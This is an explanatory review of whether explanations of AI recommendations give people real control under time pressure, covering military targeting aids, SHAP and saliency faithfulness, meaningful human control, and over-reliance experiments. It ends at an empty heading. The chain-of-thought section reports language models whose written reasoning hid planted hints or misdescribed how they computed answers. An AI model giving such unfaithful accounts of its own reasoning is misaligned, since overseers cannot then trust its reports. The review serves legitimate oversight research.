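# Do explanations of AI recommendations give people real control when time is short?

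## What counts as an explanation, as control and as time pressure

A decision support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person keeps the formal power to accept, change or reject them. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. In both settings developers often add an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that indicates why the system produced its output. They hope that a person who sees the reason can catch a mistake in time and fairly be held responsible for the decision afterwards.

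In an invented case, an intelligence analyst is looking at an aerial image. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, has drawn a box around a vehicle and labelled it a missile launcher, with a score of 0.90. The reason shown below the label is "long tube on vehicle bed, consistent with launch canister". A clock counts down from four minutes because the aircraft that could strike the vehicle is running low on fuel. The vehicle is really a truck carrying drainage pipe, but the analyst does not know this and has to press approve or reject.

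### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The analyst is not operating an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after someone activates it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The analyst knows all of these. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) attribute the difference to the role that designers give people. A decision support system gives advice, which a person may accept, revise or reject.

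Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, looked at what vendors and governments were proposing for commanders and found software for mapping friendly and enemy forces, pairing weapons with targets, drafting courses of action and forecasting the outcome of combat, often in a single product. Which of these tasks the software does affects how many people get a chance to notice an error. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, recorded a panel at which Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said that an object detection still passes to people who can catch mistakes, while a machine that selects actions leaves people much less chance to do so.

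So we can't tell much about human control just from the presence of a person. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with AI systems that support targeting decisions and found that both affect the human role in those decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

Developers can attach several quite different things to the label "missile launcher".

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. A widely used method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who built it on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. For an input i out of n inputs, the score is

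φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the model's average output when it has only those inputs. The result is a weighted average of how much the output changes when input i is added to each possible combination of the others.

Suppose the classifier has just two inputs, the tube and the bare ground, and compare two versions of it.

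| Inputs available | Output of classifier A | Output of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tube only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Bare ground only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With two inputs, every weight in the formula is one half. In classifier A, adding the tube alone raises the output by 0.30, and adding it to the bare ground raises the output by 0.60, so the tube scores 0.45. The bare ground raises the output by 0.20 alone and by 0.50 when added to the tube, so it scores 0.35. Adding both scores to the base value of 0.10 gives 0.90, the number on the analyst's screen. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when its contribution grows.

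Classifier B gets the same scores, 0.45 and 0.35, but it behaves differently. If the software raises an alert above 0.50, removing the bare ground drops classifier A's output to 0.40 and prevents the alert, while classifier B's output is 0.55 and the alert is still raised. The scores are calculated correctly for both classifiers, but an analyst who sees only the scores cannot tell which classifier is running. The analyst therefore cannot tell whether the bare ground was decisive, which is what they would most want to know.

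Calculating exact scores takes four evaluations of the model for two inputs but more than a million for twenty, so software for real systems estimates the scores from samples or by regression. Many of these shortcuts assume that inputs vary independently, which is a poor assumption if most launchers in the training pictures stood on bare ground.

A saliency map shows feature attribution for an image as a heat map drawn over it. One method, LIME, divides the image into patches, replaces some of them with the average of their neighbours, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the changes. Saliency maps are appealing when time is short largely because the analyst can read them at a glance.

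*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 survey of these methods, also lists exemplars and counterfactuals among the ways to explain a model. With exemplars, the software retrieves past images that it rates as similar to the new one, along with their confirmed labels. If it retrieves three launchers on bare ground, the analyst might wonder whether the software matched the ground rather than the object, but might just as easily conclude that the new image shows a fourth launcher.

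A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the output, for example that the label would have been "truck" without the bare ground. This fact distinguishes classifier A from classifier B. A researcher can check it by making the change and running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applied that check to language models that proposed edits to flip their own predictions. Their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

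Many screens show confidence scores next to explanations, but a score doesn't explain why the software made a recommendation. At best, a score of 0.90 means that nine in ten such alerts are right. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a related but more informative method, conformal prediction, in which the software outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set contains both "launcher" and "truck", the analyst at least learns that the doubt is between those labels.

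The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, a reason in ordinary language, usually generated by a language model. The sentence about the launch canister is an example. A written rationale takes seconds to read and needs no training to understand, but it may not reflect how the classifier arrived at its label.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes that the reasons stated for a prediction of reoffending are the real ones. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting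 an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, does this for heat maps by replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. One run starts with the pixels the map marks as most important, and another starts with the least important. The classifier's score falls further in the first run if the map is faithful, and by the same amount in both if the map is uninformative.

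Some popular methods have done badly on tests of this kind. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which some saliency maps were insensitive to the model's parameters and several attribution methods ranked features little better than chance. It also warns that results depend on design choices, such as what replaces the deleted pixels, so a single pass or fail deserves some suspicion.

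Annotators can mark where the vehicle is, but nobody can mark in advance which evidence the classifier used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) concludes that a heat map may sit on the object and be unfaithful, or fall on the surroundings and be faithful because the model relies on them. In the truck image, a map centred on the pipe would look sensible, while one centred on the bare ground would look broken even though it would expose the error. An analyst with four minutes and no warning about this could well prefer the map centred on the pipe.

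*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of when a written rationale counts as an explanation. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must make a difference to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would matter. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. The reasoning must include every critical cause. It must also follow sound standards of inference, though they relax this requirement because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

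The evidence Barez and colleagues collect shows models failing each requirement somewhere. In one experiment, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of its explanations and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for nearby numbers, then described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a critique that hint tests overstate the problem. The percentages probably don't apply to current systems, but those systems still need to be tested. Few developers seem to recognize this need. In a sample of 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, about 22% treated it as a true account of the model's workings, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

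In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the gap. A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how the answer came about. They also doubt that the standard deletion tests work on language models, because a model may use background knowledge to make the same prediction after a researcher removes the relevant words. They propose treating written rationales as arguments for a person to weigh, which is sensible but takes time.

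An explanation can help an approver catch errors without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights never reflect the model's reasoning, yet users would do better with them because the nonsensical ones would put them on guard. Experiments that measure whether users catch errors therefore do not measure whether explanations are faithful, and vice versa. Herrewijnen and colleagues nonetheless hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They seem to be right about an approver who must later answer for the decision. Odd highlights may be a good reason to reject a recommendation, but they do not explain why the system was wrong, and they stop being useful once they no longer happen to correlate with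 errors.

### What control requires

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people actually, and not just formally, understand, direct and answer for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where for years it had wide support but no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical basis with two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

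One of them, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children were present at the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with a classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. The truck classifier has the same fault, with bare ground in place of snow. But the "system" in their account includes the human operators and the interface, so an analyst who notices the drainage pipe can provide the tracking that the classifier lacks. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps the analyst do so.

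The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and likely effects, and the same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know the system's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Requiring both kinds of understanding in one person is demanding, but that person need not be the one who presses approve.

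Whose reasons count is still in dispute. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, which are further removed. It notes that a system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail the distal ones. For example, software that reliably finds the vehicles an analyst wants to find may still work against the larger purposes of the campaign. *Meaningful human control* (2021) looks for properties that engineers can build, and treats tracking and tracing as high-level requirements that still need to be translated into a design.

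Sterz and colleagues come closer to the person at the screen. Their oversight person is effective if and only if four things hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
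- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, on this account. Add fitting intentions and the oversight is effective as well.

Sterz and colleagues then list what helps and hinders each condition. In their scheme, every measure that makes a system more understandable serves only epistemic access. In the truck case, even a perfect explanation of the label would not give the analyst a working reject button or a commander who heeds a rejection. It would not relieve exhaustion at the end of a night shift or remove the fear of having to justify a rejection to superiors, although a clear account of the bare-ground error might give a nervous analyst something to put in the report. The explanation also provides only part of epistemic access, because the analyst needs facts about the world,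 such as who is near the vehicle, that no account of the classifier contains. Amoroso and colleagues explicitly ask for that wider knowledge. They say people must be able to check what the system has perceived, form considered judgements about its recommendations, and evaluate the likely effects of acting on them.

The conditions also affect one another, and taking away people's choice seems to make them feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

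Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, objected to the concept of "control" at the panel Woodcock recorded. She said it treats the person as an independent judge, when in practice the person's influence and the machine's become impossible to separate. She also said it reduces a matter of degree to yes or no. Her objection is strong against any checklist but weaker against Sterz and colleagues, who treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

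### Measuring reliance

Experiments can partly answer whether an explanation helps, but they need something to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person may distrust a system but follow it anyway because there is no time to do otherwise. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

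| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overall accuracy can hide what happens in these cells. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One analyst approves everything and makes 90 correct decisions. Another rejects 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also 8 of the 90 right ones, and so also makes 90 correct decisions. The first analyst over-relies on all 10 wrong recommendations, the second on 2. If each wrong approval means a strike on a truck driver, the first analyst approves eight more of these strikes than the second, despite the equal totals. A useful experiment therefore reports over-reliance as a share of the wrong recommendations and under-reliance as a share of the right ones. It also helps to have people answer alone before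 they see the advice, so that coincidental agreement is not counted as reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. It is only one cause of over-reliance. If the pipe were invisible at the image's resolution, an analyst who approved the strike would have over-relied without any automation bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias grows as systems improve, because it is rational to turn to other things when the software is nearly always right, and long runs without trouble then make people careless.

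There is little evidence on how to improve appropriate reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies from 2018 onwards that measured it objectively. Interventions improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, which seriously limits what they can show about how a trained analyst or a doctor would act.

### Inherent and induced time pressure

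A deadline limits control in two ways. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, which removes epistemic access, and that an override option open for a split second removes causal power as well. Speed alone does not rule out control, since they count a factory worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone as exercising real oversight. But that worker can easily see the danger, while the analyst has to work to find the error, and this work is the verification cost of the recommendation.

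Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two sources of time pressure. Time is inherently scarce when the situation sets the limit, as with a nuclear missile that will land less than half an hour after launch. Scarcity is induced when an organisation creates it, for instance by pressing its staff to keep pace with the machine's output. Most of the remedies depend on the source, since a commander can lift a quota or assign more reviewers but cannot slow a missile. Many real deadlines mix the two. The fuel in the analyst's aircraft is a physical limit, while the number of other alerts waiting in the queue results from a staffing decision.

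When the time limit is inherent, people have to do some of the thinking beforehand. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that control is meaningful only when people have enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which people exercise as it arises. Prior control leaves more room for deliberation but relies on older information than real-time control does. If designers hand a person a real-time decision with too little time or information, that person becomes a scapegoat for a fault in the design.

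Explanations use up some of the same time. Jurriaan van Diggelen told Woodcock's panel that a user who cannot explain how a system arrived at its output may follow it blindly, but that a user who receives too much information has no time to consider it. He suggested keeping explanations brief. But a brief explanation can omit relevant information, as the short reason on the analyst's screen omits the bare ground.

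In war, the time has to stretch to a legal judgement as well. The ICRC names three rules that apply to the use of AI as to any other means of warfare:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.

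In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insisted that people, not the system, must decide whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that decision. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, had said earlier on Woodcock's panel that software that detects the shape of a tank supplies a technical proxy and has not judged whether it is lawful to attack that tank at that moment.

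## Logic puzzles against a timer

Time pressure is hard to study in real decisions because nobody can rerun a strike or a diagnosis with more time or a different screen. In a laboratory, researchers can choose a task with a known right answer, decide how often the software errs, and add or remove a time limit. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with logic puzzles about sick aliens in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*.

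### Prescribing medicines to aliens

Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The participants, members of the public recruited online, had to pick one medicine. In one puzzle the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under the puzzle's rules, brain fog causes low blood pressure, and an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquilizers. The software recommended tranquilizers and gave low blood pressure as the reason.

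A participant could confirm in two steps that tranquilizers would work. But vitamins would also work, by a different chain of rules, and only the medicine that treated the most symptoms earned full marks. Tranquilizers treated four symptoms and vitamins treated three. To compare them, the participant had to work through the rule for vitamins, which the explanation didn't mention.

Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

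- No help.
- Help before answering: the recommendation and explanation appeared with the puzzle.
- Help after a first answer: people answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds.
- A mix: each puzzle came with one of these three arrangements at random.

The timed version had two clocks, one of which counted down the whole session. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but people could overrun it without penalty. Those who got help after a first answer had a suggested 20 seconds more to reconsider.

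The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half marks for inferior medicines, it would have scored 0.70 by itself. Swaroop and colleagues counted copying either an inferior or a wrong recommendation as over-reliance. An inferior medicine passes a quick check, so the over-reliance rates would probably be lower under a narrower definition that covered only medicines that didn't work.

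### What the timer changed

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in alternate blocks. In the second, 316 people each worked through a single 20-minute block, either with the timer on throughout or without it. Each cell below shows the average without the timer, then with it.

| Experiment and condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
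|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no help | 0.58, 0.59 | 63, 41 | n/a |
| 1, help before answering | 0.74, 0.72 | 48, 39 | 51%, 56% |
| 1, help after a first answer | 0.75, 0.75 | 65, 56 | 37%, 42% |
| 1, mix | 0.70, 0.65 | 61, 44 | 59%, 65% |
| 2, no help | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | n/a |
| 2, help before answering | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| 2, help after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
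| 2, mix | 0.73, 0.73 | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

In the first experiment, over-reliance on help before answering rose only from 51% to 56% under the timer, a difference that could easily be chance. But the timer also affected the untimed figures. People who started without the timer behaved differently in their later untimed block, after they had worked under the timer. They had learned to work fast and kept doing so without it. Swaroop and colleagues don't know why, and they observed people only for minutes. If the habit also forms at work, an organisation that rushes its reviewers through a crisis may not restore the slower pace just by lifting the quota.

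They designed the second experiment to avoid this problem, and in it the timer had a clear effect. When people got help before answering, over-reliance rose from 41% without the timer to 59% with it. Since 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, people copied about 24 flawed recommendations per 100 puzzles with the timer and about 16 without it.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74. Under the timer, people who got help before answering scored about as well as those who got it after a first answer (0.74 against 0.76) and took 14 seconds less per puzzle. People without any help did much worse. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that help before answering offers the better trade between accuracy and time. That's right if the aim is to work through cases quickly. It's a poor guide if the person is there to catch errors, because over-reliance was 59% among people who got help before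 answering, compared with 44% among those who got it after a first answer.

Some people consistently over-relied on the software much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a high half and a low half by over-reliance, and a person's half in the first ten minutes of the second experiment predicted their half in the last ten. With help, the low half did better than both unaided people and the software alone. The high half never beat both, and under the timer they did better than unaided people but not measurably better than the software, so their approval added nothing detectable to its output. This comparison could be circular, since copying flawed answers lowers accuracy by definition, but the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people on the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

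The paper calls over-reliance a trait, but measuring it in one sitting on one task is weak evidence for that, and personality questionnaires did not significantly predict it. It may still be possible to tailor the timing of help to the person. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, the half of participants who over-relied more scored 55% when help came before they answered and 70% when it came after. The other half did no better with later help than with earlier help.

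These results can't show what effect the explanations had, because every recommendation came with one. Compared with a recommendation alone, the explanations may have reduced over-reliance, increased it, or made no difference. Swaroop and colleagues list this as an open question. They also point out that their explanations were unusually easy to check.

### Checking against redoing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, compared recommendations with and without explanations, though without a timer. They treat over-reliance as partly a choice. A person can accept a recommendation unexamined, which takes almost no effort but risks an error, or can put in the effort to solve the problem alone or use the explanation to check the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when checking the answer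 with it takes much less effort than redoing the task. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as the task itself. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the software's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage.

The task was a maze with four possible exits. Simulated software named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the proposed path drawn on the maze. When the software was wrong, its path went through a wall.

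When people saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied on it more as the mazes got larger. The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve themselves without much trouble. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, because people had to trace them onto the maze step by step. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to fifty also reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts.

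In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each faced about three wrong recommendations. It is also a questionable model for real systems, because software that can detect that its path crosses a wall could discard the path and look for another. In the ordinary version, too, every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. The analyst looking at the pipe truck has no such proof, because "long tube on vehicle bed" is true of both the truck and a launcher.

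Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They checked 29 comparisons from earlier experiments to see whether a person and software together did better than either alone. In 21 comparisons, the combination did not. In three it did, but recommendations with confidence scores did just as well without any explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation let people verify the answer, for example by quoting the sentence from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, so the results may support their argument less well than they appear to. But most of the failures involved feature attribution or highlighted words, and it's hard to see how either could prove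 an answer right.

They also explain why a check can be incomplete. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A path drawn to one exit shows that the exit is reachable, but not whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. They didn't test this, but the alien puzzles have the same structure, because a reason for tranquilizers gives no information about vitamins. An analyst deciding between "launcher" and "truck" would likewise need the evidence for both.

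Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. A path through the maze is useful even if the software found the exit some other way.

A task can also be difficult because the answer is ambiguous. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and name each person's profession, for example physician or surgeon. The biographies took similar effort to read, but some fitted two professions about equally well. On clear cases, highlighting the words that had influenced the software reduced agreement with its mistakes, but this benefit disappeared as the cases became more ambiguous. The evidence is somewhat fragile, because the differences were not significant when Zhang and colleagues grouped the cases into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with unaided answers.

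This is compatible with the maze result, where explanations helped only with the hardest problems, even though it looks like the opposite. A large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone can recognise a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but a reader who can't tell which profession is right has nothing to check the highlights against. The pipe truck is closer to the biographies, because when the image resolution is poor, even close attention to the explanation may not settle what the object is.

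### A time budget

The maze experiments had no deadline, so the comparison between checking and redoing has to be extended. Let T be the time available, r the time to read the recommendation and explanation, v the time to check the answer with their help, a the time to enter a decision, and s the time to do the task without help. An explanation saves effort if r + v < s. It allows a complete check before the deadline only if

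r + v + a ≤ T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software shows the analyst a close-up of the vehicle next to a reference picture of a real launcher with its hinges and lifting arms marked. Reading the display takes 5 seconds, comparing the pictures takes 17, and entering a decision takes 3, for a total of 25. Identifying the vehicle from scratch would take 60 seconds, plus 3 to enter the decision.

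| Time available | Check with the explanation (25 s) | Work from scratch (63 s) | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Fits | Fits | Saves 38 seconds |
| 30 seconds | Fits | Does not fit | Makes a check possible |
| 20 seconds | Does not fit | Does not fit | Leaves the check unfinished |

With 30 seconds, the analyst can do a real check, but only with the explanation. The same explanation of the same image is not enough when the limit is 20 seconds, because the analyst spends 5 seconds reading it and has only 12 left for a comparison that needs 17 before having to press a button. The explanation may even do harm in that case, if reading a reason makes the label more convincing and the analyst has no time to test it.

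In practice, the time limit often depends on how many alerts are in the queue. One analyst who must clear 120 alerts an hour has 30 seconds for each. If the software starts producing 180 alerts an hour, the analyst has only 20 seconds, and the explanation no longer helps, although nobody has changed it. Adding a second analyst would raise the time to 40 seconds per alert, but it would not help if the 20-second limit were set by a missile's flight time.

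An average checking time below the limit doesn't mean that the analyst can fully check every alert. Suppose half of the alerts take 15 seconds to check and half take 35, for an average of 25. Under an hourly quota that allows an average of 30 seconds per alert, the analyst can use the time saved on quick cases to finish the slow ones. But with a strict cut-off at 30 seconds, the analyst can't finish checking any of the slow cases. The software's errors are probably mostly among those cases, and if so, the analyst will miss most of the errors.

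The alien puzzles only partly fit this calculation. Without the timer, people who got help before answering took 76 seconds on average, so the suggested 60 seconds was too short for their usual way of working. But under the timer they took 41 seconds and left 19 unused. The clock for the whole session probably explains some of this, since time spent on one alien left less for the others. So a complete check requires enough time, but people may not use the time they have. How long they read and whether a wrong explanation persuades them are questions for other experiments.

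### Rushing the first look or the final decision

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for each of two phases of a decision. People first worked on a problem alone and gave an initial answer. They then saw the software's suggestion and gave a final answer. The problems involved spatial reasoning or estimating a count.

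Limiting the time for the initial answer had different effects on the two kinds of problem. The time for the final answer had a more consistent effect, and people with longer to weigh the suggestion followed it more often. But they mostly kept their initial answers.

This seems to contradict the alien experiments, in which people under pressure copied the software more. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer comes first, could plausibly explain both results. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry stop early. They therefore stay closer to the software's answer when it appears with the problem, and closer to their own when they answer alone first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) supports only the first of these claims, with an experiment in which a strategy based on giving people more time reduced anchoring to the software's answer.

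If that is right, asking for a first answer protects people against bad advice, but those with no time left to reconsider will also ignore good advice. A hurried first answer may also be poor. In the alien puzzles, people without help scored only 0.51 under the timer in the second experiment. Anyone setting a deadline therefore has to decide how much time to allow for the first answer and how much for reconsidering it, which a rule of "one minute per case" does not specify.

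Research from 2026 has moved from single choices to longer work with language models. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of mixed reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Some could use a language model from the start, others only in the last third of the time or not at all. With 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who began without the model did better, while people with early access remembered less of the documents and barely benefited from the extra time.

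The experiment measured the quality of an argument, not whether people caught a wrong recommendation, so it can't confirm the alien results. But it is relevant to whether someone can answer for a decision afterwards, which is hard if they don't remember the evidence. The groups rated their own thinking almost the same, so asking reviewers whether they feel in control probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

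In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 40 experienced freelance programmers who had either one hour or four to build web applications with AI tools of their choice. The score estimates the share of steps that using the tool saved a person, so someone who takes 60 steps and would otherwise have needed 100 scores 0.40. It averaged 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Programmers with one hour reused the tool's output directly in 26% of their labelled interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often.

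This is weaker support than it seems, because Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to test their score. The number of steps without the tool is also a language model's estimate. Older and simpler measures, such as the fraction of code that came from the tool, differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

### From puzzles to trained operators

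Unlike the programmers, the people prescribing for aliens were not doing their own kind of work, and everything they needed was on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues consider this a key limitation, because real decisions usually draw on what a person already knows. Knowledge should make checking faster. An analyst who has seen hundreds of launchers may notice missing hinges in two seconds, which changes v in the inequality more than any redesign of the explanation would. Knowledge may also make an ambiguous case clear. But a quick glance that is usually right can replace the slow check altogether, whereas the alien puzzles forced everyone to reason step by step. Only experiments with professionals, such as clinicians, can show which effect is larger.

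The stakes were also very different. The best performer in each alien condition won three dollars, and an overrun carried no penalty. Since larger bonuses reduced over-reliance in the mazes, an operator who knows that a mistake could kill someone may check more carefully. But an operator who has 20 seconds can't finish a check that takes 25, however much the result matters.

The frequency of errors probably had the opposite effect. Two in five recommendations were flawed in the alien puzzles and one in five in the mazes, so participants had frequent reason to be suspicious. An operator whose software errs once in a hundred cases could work a whole shift without encountering an error. The rates of 44% and 59% therefore can't be applied to a control room, and they may well be too low for software that is nearly always right.

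## Explanations that persuade whether the advice is right or wrong

Swaroop and colleagues gave an explanation with every recommendation, and the maze experiments had no deadline, so we can't learn from either what an explanation does for someone in a hurry. Haduong and Smith (2024) varied both the explanation and the pressure in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

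### Hotel reviews, penalties and a 30-second limit

In the study, 302 participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. People get about 55% right on this task, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the software's advice, which was wrong half the time, and confirmed or changed their answer.

Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The ordinary scheme paid 50 cents for a correct answer. The penalty scheme paid the same but deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and the timed scheme paid only for correct answers within 30 seconds. Some participants saw the advice without an explanation. Others saw the review with words highlighted by LIME, a feature attribution method, or read a short rationale written by ChatGPT.

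Haduong and Smith measured how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the advice was wrong. For each explanation, the table compares each kind of pressure with the ordinary scheme.

| Explanation | Pressure | Switching to right advice | Holding out against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Penalty | Little change | Fell 6% |
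| None | Time limit | Little change | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Penalty | Rose | No change |
| Highlighted words | Time limit | Fell | Fell |
| Written rationale | Penalty | Fell 5% | Fell 8% |
| Written rationale | Time limit | Fell | Fell |

Under the ordinary scheme, the written rationale helped on both measures, but either the penalty or the time limit cancelled the benefit. Highlights made people less willing to accept right advice, perhaps because they marked uninformative words such as "is". The penalty partly reversed this effect, but people shown highlights still did no better than those given no explanation. No type of explanation worked well under the time limit.

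With the limit, people spent 20 seconds on a review instead of their usual 30, even though they could have taken longer. The same happened with the alien puzzles. One participant admitted simply going along with the AI in the timed cases, and Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely on it more. But in their figures, hurried people with an explanation became worse both at accepting right advice and at refusing wrong advice. This suggests that they were worse at telling the two apart, not just more inclined to follow the AI.

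The evidence for particular pairings of pressure and explanation is weak. The regressions show that pressure lowered accuracy overall, but they have no term for these pairings, so the table is based on differences between averages. The task also gave people little to check. One rationale for labeling a review deceptive was that it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. But every review in the experiment was positive, so the same could be said of many genuine ones.

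### The time it takes to read a reason

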